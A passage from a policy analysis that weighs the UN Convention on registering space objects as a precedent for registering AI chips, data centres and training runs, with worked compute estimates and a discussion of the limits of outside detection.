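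The authors of the registry proposals draw mainly on domestic regulation and nuclear controls. Hadfield and colleagues compare AI registration with the registration of companies, securities dealers, firms that handle nuclear materials, and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. McKernon and colleagues begin with four examples:

- the US Food and Drug Administration's registries of drugs, food facilities and medical devices;
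- the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, which covers substances that companies make or import in quantities above one tonne a year;
- the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's registry of products containing nuclear material;
- the US Federal Select Agent Program, which keeps a database of organisations that handle dangerous pathogens and toxins, inspects them, and runs background checks on key staff.

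Belfield's proposal for international control borrows from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The paper also compares advance approval of risky training runs with the licensing of rocket launches, but licensing takes place before a state has anything to register under the Convention. Jones likewise compares the chip register to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and defends making the register public by pointing to the IAEA's open database of nuclear reactors.

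Arms control and environmental treaties also dominate more recent work on AI agreements. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines the termination provisions of nine earlier treaties, which cover nuclear weapons, missile defence, biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None is a space treaty, but the Registration Convention imposes no restrictions, so a study of how to end restrictions on AI has little reason to consider it.

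The Convention is probably missing from this literature because it lacks the powers these authors want. A national registry has to obtain information from companies, so a domestic regulator such as the Food and Drug Administration is an obvious model. International proposals are largely about detecting secret training runs, so their authors turn to the IAEA and its inspectors. But we can learn little from regulators and inspectors with legal powers about what happens when governments simply report on themselves. The Convention's record is more useful for that question than most of the precedents AI researchers have chosen.

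### A comparison from geoengineering

Researchers in another field have used the UN Register as a precedent. *From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026) discusses how countries might coordinate stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposed method of cooling the Earth by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. It examines why earlier international arrangements succeeded or failed, and cites UNOOSA's web page for the Register in a paragraph on the UN's outer space committee.

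They credit the UN system with supporting a widely accepted norm that states declare what they launch. But they argue that because the system has no independent measurement, states register late, describe functions vaguely and reveal too little about military satellites. They conclude that "a registry without verification degrades into self-reporting whose accuracy cannot be checked."

They propose making declarations unnecessary for detecting violations. Manufacturers would give the particles a chemical signature, so that any country could collect a sample from the atmosphere and trace its origin. Countries would also measure the particle layer directly to calculate how much it was cooling the Earth. The closest precedent they find is the monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, whose more than 300 stations detected all six North Korean nuclear tests without relying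 on North Korea to report them.

Yahav and colleagues' description of the Register's faults matches the compliance record, but their explanation is less convincing, because states register satellites late even though outsiders already track nearly everything in orbit. The claim that nobody can check the entries is also too strong, since tracking data can confirm a reported orbit, though not a satellite's purpose. Yahav and colleagues also have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Three of the four work for Stardust Labs, which researches this form of geoengineering, and the fourth is a paid consultant to the company. A finding that self-reporting fails without physical tracing supports the case for the traceable particles that the paper promotes.

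## Which parts of the Convention would work for AI?

The Convention's system would suit AI chips and data centres better than training runs or models. Chips and data centres are physical, so governments can count them and outsiders can sometimes see them. A training run leaves little evidence that outsiders can see, and a finished model is a set of files that people can copy. The table compares all three with space objects. Its AI columns draw on existing proposals to show the arrangements that seem most workable.

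| Feature | Space objects | Models | Training runs | Chips and data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thing registered | A single physical object | Files that people can copy and alter | An event lasting weeks or months | Physical objects |
| Trigger | Launch into orbit or beyond | Release to users | Crossing a compute threshold | Manufacture, sale or construction |
| Responsible state | A launching State | The developer's state | Several candidates | The state where the hardware is |
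| Timing | After launch | Before release | Before training | At sale or before operation |
| Access | Public | Mostly confidential | Mostly confidential | Partly public |
| Means of checking | Radars and telescopes | Tests of the model | Company records and inspections | Sales records, satellite images and inspections |

### Where AI differs from satellites

A satellite remains one object for as long as it exists. Masson-Zwaan and colleagues advise against registering even a large constellation as a single entry, because countries need to identify individual satellites for liability and salvage. No registry could identify individual models in this way, because anyone who has a model's files can copy them, fine-tune a copy (train it further, usually on a small amount of new data) or distil it (train another model to imitate its answers). A developer could register the original model or a whole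 family of versions, but a government could not learn from that entry how many copies exist or who has altered them.

The Convention requires an object to be registered if it reaches orbit, but not if it makes only a short sub-orbital flight. Reaching orbit is a physical fact, whereas a compute threshold is a number lawmakers choose, and usually only the developer knows whether a training run has crossed it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

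Computation is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Reasoning training teaches a model to work through difficult problems. According to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, an article by the research group Epoch AI, this training probably now improves leading models more per unit of computation than their initial training does. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable while adding little to the total computation that a registry counts.

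The Convention's timing would suit models poorly. Even Russia's national rules, which are strict on paper, give satellite operators five days after launch to report and the space agency another seven to register the object. If a developer published a model's files, thousands of people could download them within those 12 days, and no government could recall the copies. Registering training runs would give governments more warning. Belfield notes that the most capable systems take months to train, so a government notified at the start would have time to ask questions before release.

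Full public access would also give companies a reason to keep their entries vague, as governments do for military satellites. Google explained in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that it does not publish exact figures for training computation because, combined with other details, they could reveal its methods to competitors. It would probably work better to let anyone check whether a model is registered but allow only officials to read the details, as McKernon and colleagues propose. Large data centres need less secrecy, because they are visible from above and many local authorities publish their building and pollution permits.

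### A hypothetical training run

Suppose a developer in country A trains a model with 2×10²⁶ FLOP, twice the threshold in California's law. The developer rents chips in data centres in countries B and C, and the chips belong to a company in country D.

Analysts often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, meaning the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the H100's peak speed as 1.979×10¹⁵ operations per second in the 8-bit format that most frontier training runs use. Large runs typically achieve 30–50% of the peak, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*. At 40%, the job requires:

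2×10²⁶ ÷ (1.979×10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

With 10,000 chips in each of B and C, the run would take about 146 days.

Under the Convention's definition of a launching State, A resembles a state that procures a launch, while B and C provide the territory. D's position is less clear, because it would qualify only if its company's chips counted as a "facility", and the drafters had launch sites in mind.

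The three or four states would then have to agree on which of them should register the run. Satellite practice suggests that A, the developer's home state, should do it. Without a clear agreement, each state could assume that another had registered the run. This happened with Zarya, a module of the International Space Station that Russia built and launched for the United States in 1998. Russia noted that the module was under American registration, but Jakhu and colleagues report that the relevant US documents omit it. An AI agreement could avoid this by assigning responsibility for registration in advance.

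Registration would also have less legal effect for AI than it does for space objects. B and C already have authority over data centres on their own soil, and registering the run would not give A any power to inspect them. It would be better for A to register the run and for B and C to register the data centres. Officials could then compare the two records, and they would have reason to investigate a large block of computing time with no matching run.

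An entry based on the Convention's five items might look like this:

| Convention item | AI equivalent | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|---|
| Launching State or States | States involved | A, B and C; D disputed |
| Designator | Name of the run | A-2027-01 |
| Date and place of launch | Dates and places of training | 1 March to 25 July 2027, in B and C |
| Basic orbital parameters | Basic computing figures | 2×10²⁶ FLOP on 20,000 H100-equivalents |
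| General function | General function | General-purpose language model |

Anyone could check whether these figures were consistent. In 146 days, 20,000 H100s would perform between 1.5×10²⁶ and 2.5×10²⁶ FLOP, depending on how efficiently the developer used them. North Korea's 2012 satellite entry passed a similar check, but other countries could also track the satellite, whereas they could not observe the training run. If the developer reported only half the chips and half the computation, the figures would still be consistent, and the run would appear to be at California's threshold.

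The last line of the entry is accurate but gives other countries very little information. Unlike a vaguely described military satellite, a general-purpose model has no single function. An official would learn much more from tests of whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, but the entry contains no test results. It also omits the training data, the developer's protection against theft, and anything that happens to the model afterwards.

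A registry of final training runs would also leave out most of a developer's research computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million of that going on the final training runs for released models. The remaining 90% or so paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research.

### Why a high registration rate could mislead

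States have registered about 85% of satellites. A registry of training runs that did equally well would miss 15 of every 100. A total of 100 runs is realistic, because *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 45 and 148 released models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 81.

How much the gap matters depends on which 15 runs are missing. Suppose that five of the 100 produce dangerous models. If runs go unregistered at random, the chance that all five are on the registry is:

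(85 × 84 × 83 × 82 × 81) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.44

Even if no developer deliberately evades registration, there is a 56% chance that the registry misses at least one of the five dangerous models. If the developers of all five avoid registering, the registry misses all of them, but its reported coverage is still 85%.

Public information about AI is less complete for closed systems. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found estimates of training computation for 43 of 62 selected AI systems, or 69%. The estimates covered all 35 systems whose developers had released the model files, but only eight of the 27 closed systems, and none of the closed systems released in 2026. The sample is not a full list of models, but it illustrates how an overall rate can hide a near-total lack of information about the newest closed systems.

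A registry could weight its coverage rate by computation, so that missing a huge run would lower the rate more than missing a small one. The weighted rate would still not show whether the missing runs were dangerous, and calculating it would require knowing their size.

### How much can outsiders detect?

Without an independent count like the satellite tracking catalogue, 85 registered training runs could be 85% of 100 or 57% of 150.

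Data centres are the easiest part of AI to count from outside. Epoch AI looks for them in news reports, permits and satellite images. Large AI data centres usually have outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. Researchers measure the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the computers use, then combine this with chip sales data to estimate computing capacity.

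This outside count has improved quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that when the project began, its 13 American sites held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. The project covered an estimated 44% across 86 sites by September 2026, and 46% by 3 December. However, the 90% confidence interval for the latest figure runs from 30% to 79%, so researchers are quite uncertain how much they are missing.

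The method also works in countries that publish less. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the capacity of about 81,000 H100s. That would be enough to complete the hypothetical run in 36 days. But outsiders often cannot tell who is using a data centre, and they cannot tell from its capacity whether its chips are training a new model or answering users' questions. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), satellite images are unlikely even to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds.

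Smaller sites are much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that outsiders can detect most data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which need roughly 10 megawatts of power. A site a tenth of that size can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container. In the one small test behind the 10,000 figure, an image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the figure assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

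The two data centres in the hypothetical example are at the 10,000-chip limit. A developer could spread the same job over more, smaller sites, although coordinating training between distant data centres is harder. Inspectors might then need other evidence, such as equipment suppliers' records, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using to find undeclared data centres.

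Sales records are a better way to count chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If those were all H100s in one place, they could complete the hypothetical run in about three days. A registry could do better with new chips because so few factories make them, and those factories' production records would serve much the same purpose as a list of rocket launches.

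Training runs are the hardest to measure. When a developer does not report its computation, Epoch AI estimates it from the chips and time used, from the model's size and the amount of training data, or from the model's test scores. It grades each estimate by its margin of error. If its central estimate for the hypothetical run were exactly right, the 90% ranges would be:

| Epoch AI's grade | Margin | Range for a 2×10²⁶ FLOP run |
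|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | 6.7×10²⁵ to 6×10²⁶ |
| Likely | 10 times either way | 2×10²⁵ to 2×10²⁷ |
| Speculative | 31 times either way | 6.5×10²⁴ to 6.2×10²⁷ |

Even the narrowest range extends below California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, so an outsider could not be sure that the developer had crossed it. The widest range also extends below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Outsiders can make these estimates only if they know the model exists, which they may not if the company uses it only internally.

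### Is the Convention a good precedent?

The best argument for using the Convention as a precedent is that rivals took part. The United States and the Soviet Union both reported their satellites during the Cold War, when neither would have let the other inspect its military spacecraft. The Convention made this easier because it required little information and let each state run its own registry. A state that filed a vague entry for a military satellite still acknowledged that the satellite existed. Governments that distrust each other might accept an equally modest AI registry long before they accepted inspections, and they could begin with voluntary reports, as states did in space.

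The first objection to using the Convention as a model for AI is that it has no verification or penalties. States have given misleading descriptions of military satellites without consequence, and AI developers would have strong commercial reasons to be just as evasive. A registry that accepted misleading entries could also give governments false confidence.

Another problem with the Cold War comparison is that declaring a secret training run would reveal much more than declaring a satellite did. Jakhu and colleagues note that both superpowers had early-warning satellites that could detect rocket launches. Each therefore probably knew about the other's satellites before they were declared. Registration also secures a state's jurisdiction over its satellite, while a developer would gain no comparable benefit from declaring a training run.

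The Convention is a fairly strong precedent for registering large data centres, which rivals can already see, but a weak one for registering training runs. Governments could reasonably start by exchanging short lists of their largest data centres and checking them against satellite images and chip sales. To register training runs, they would need powers that the Convention does not provide, such as the power to inspect company records and penalise false reports.

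Proposals in both fields would use customers to pressure companies. The ban on unregistered AI models that Hadfield and colleagues propose is better targeted than the market-access rule for satellites, because an AI developer would submit its own entry and so would not lose sales if its government was slow to file.

Neither measure would affect a system without customers, including any model that a company keeps for its own research. A ban would also be hard to enforce once people had downloaded a model and could run it privately. Belfield's proposal to deny advanced chips to developers that break the rules would help in some of these cases, because even a developer without customers needs hardware. It would do much less to stop a developer that already had enough chips.

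### AI data centres in orbit

The Convention would apply directly to an AI data centre in orbit, because the data centre would be a space object. A launching State would have to register it and report the usual five items to the UN, including a general function such as "data processing".

The state would not have to report the number or type of chips, their computing capacity, the companies renting them or the models they trained. It could choose to record all of this in its national registry.

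If 100 satellites worked together as one data centre, each would need its own entry, and the state would not have to report that they were connected. Masson-Zwaan and colleagues also warn that the Convention is difficult to apply to objects manufactured in space or released there by another satellite. That could matter if companies assembled data centres in orbit or regularly added new modules.

If the hypothetical run moved into orbit and country B registered all the satellites, B would have jurisdiction over the hardware wherever it orbited, and C would no longer have a territorial claim. But a sale to the developer in A after launch would raise the same registration problem as any other sale in orbit.

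Outsiders would find it easier to count orbital data centres than those on the ground, since tracking networks already follow almost everything in orbit. A large solar-powered data centre would be hard to hide. Sunlight near the Earth carries about 1.36 kilowatts per square metre, so panels that converted 30% of it would need to cover roughly 25,000 square metres to supply 10 megawatts. That is more than three football pitches, although an operator could divide the area among many satellites. Observers could use the size of the panels to estimate a rough upper limit on computing capacity, but not to work out what the chips were doing. The operator could train a model in orbit and send the files to the ground, and the Convention would not require anyone to report it.
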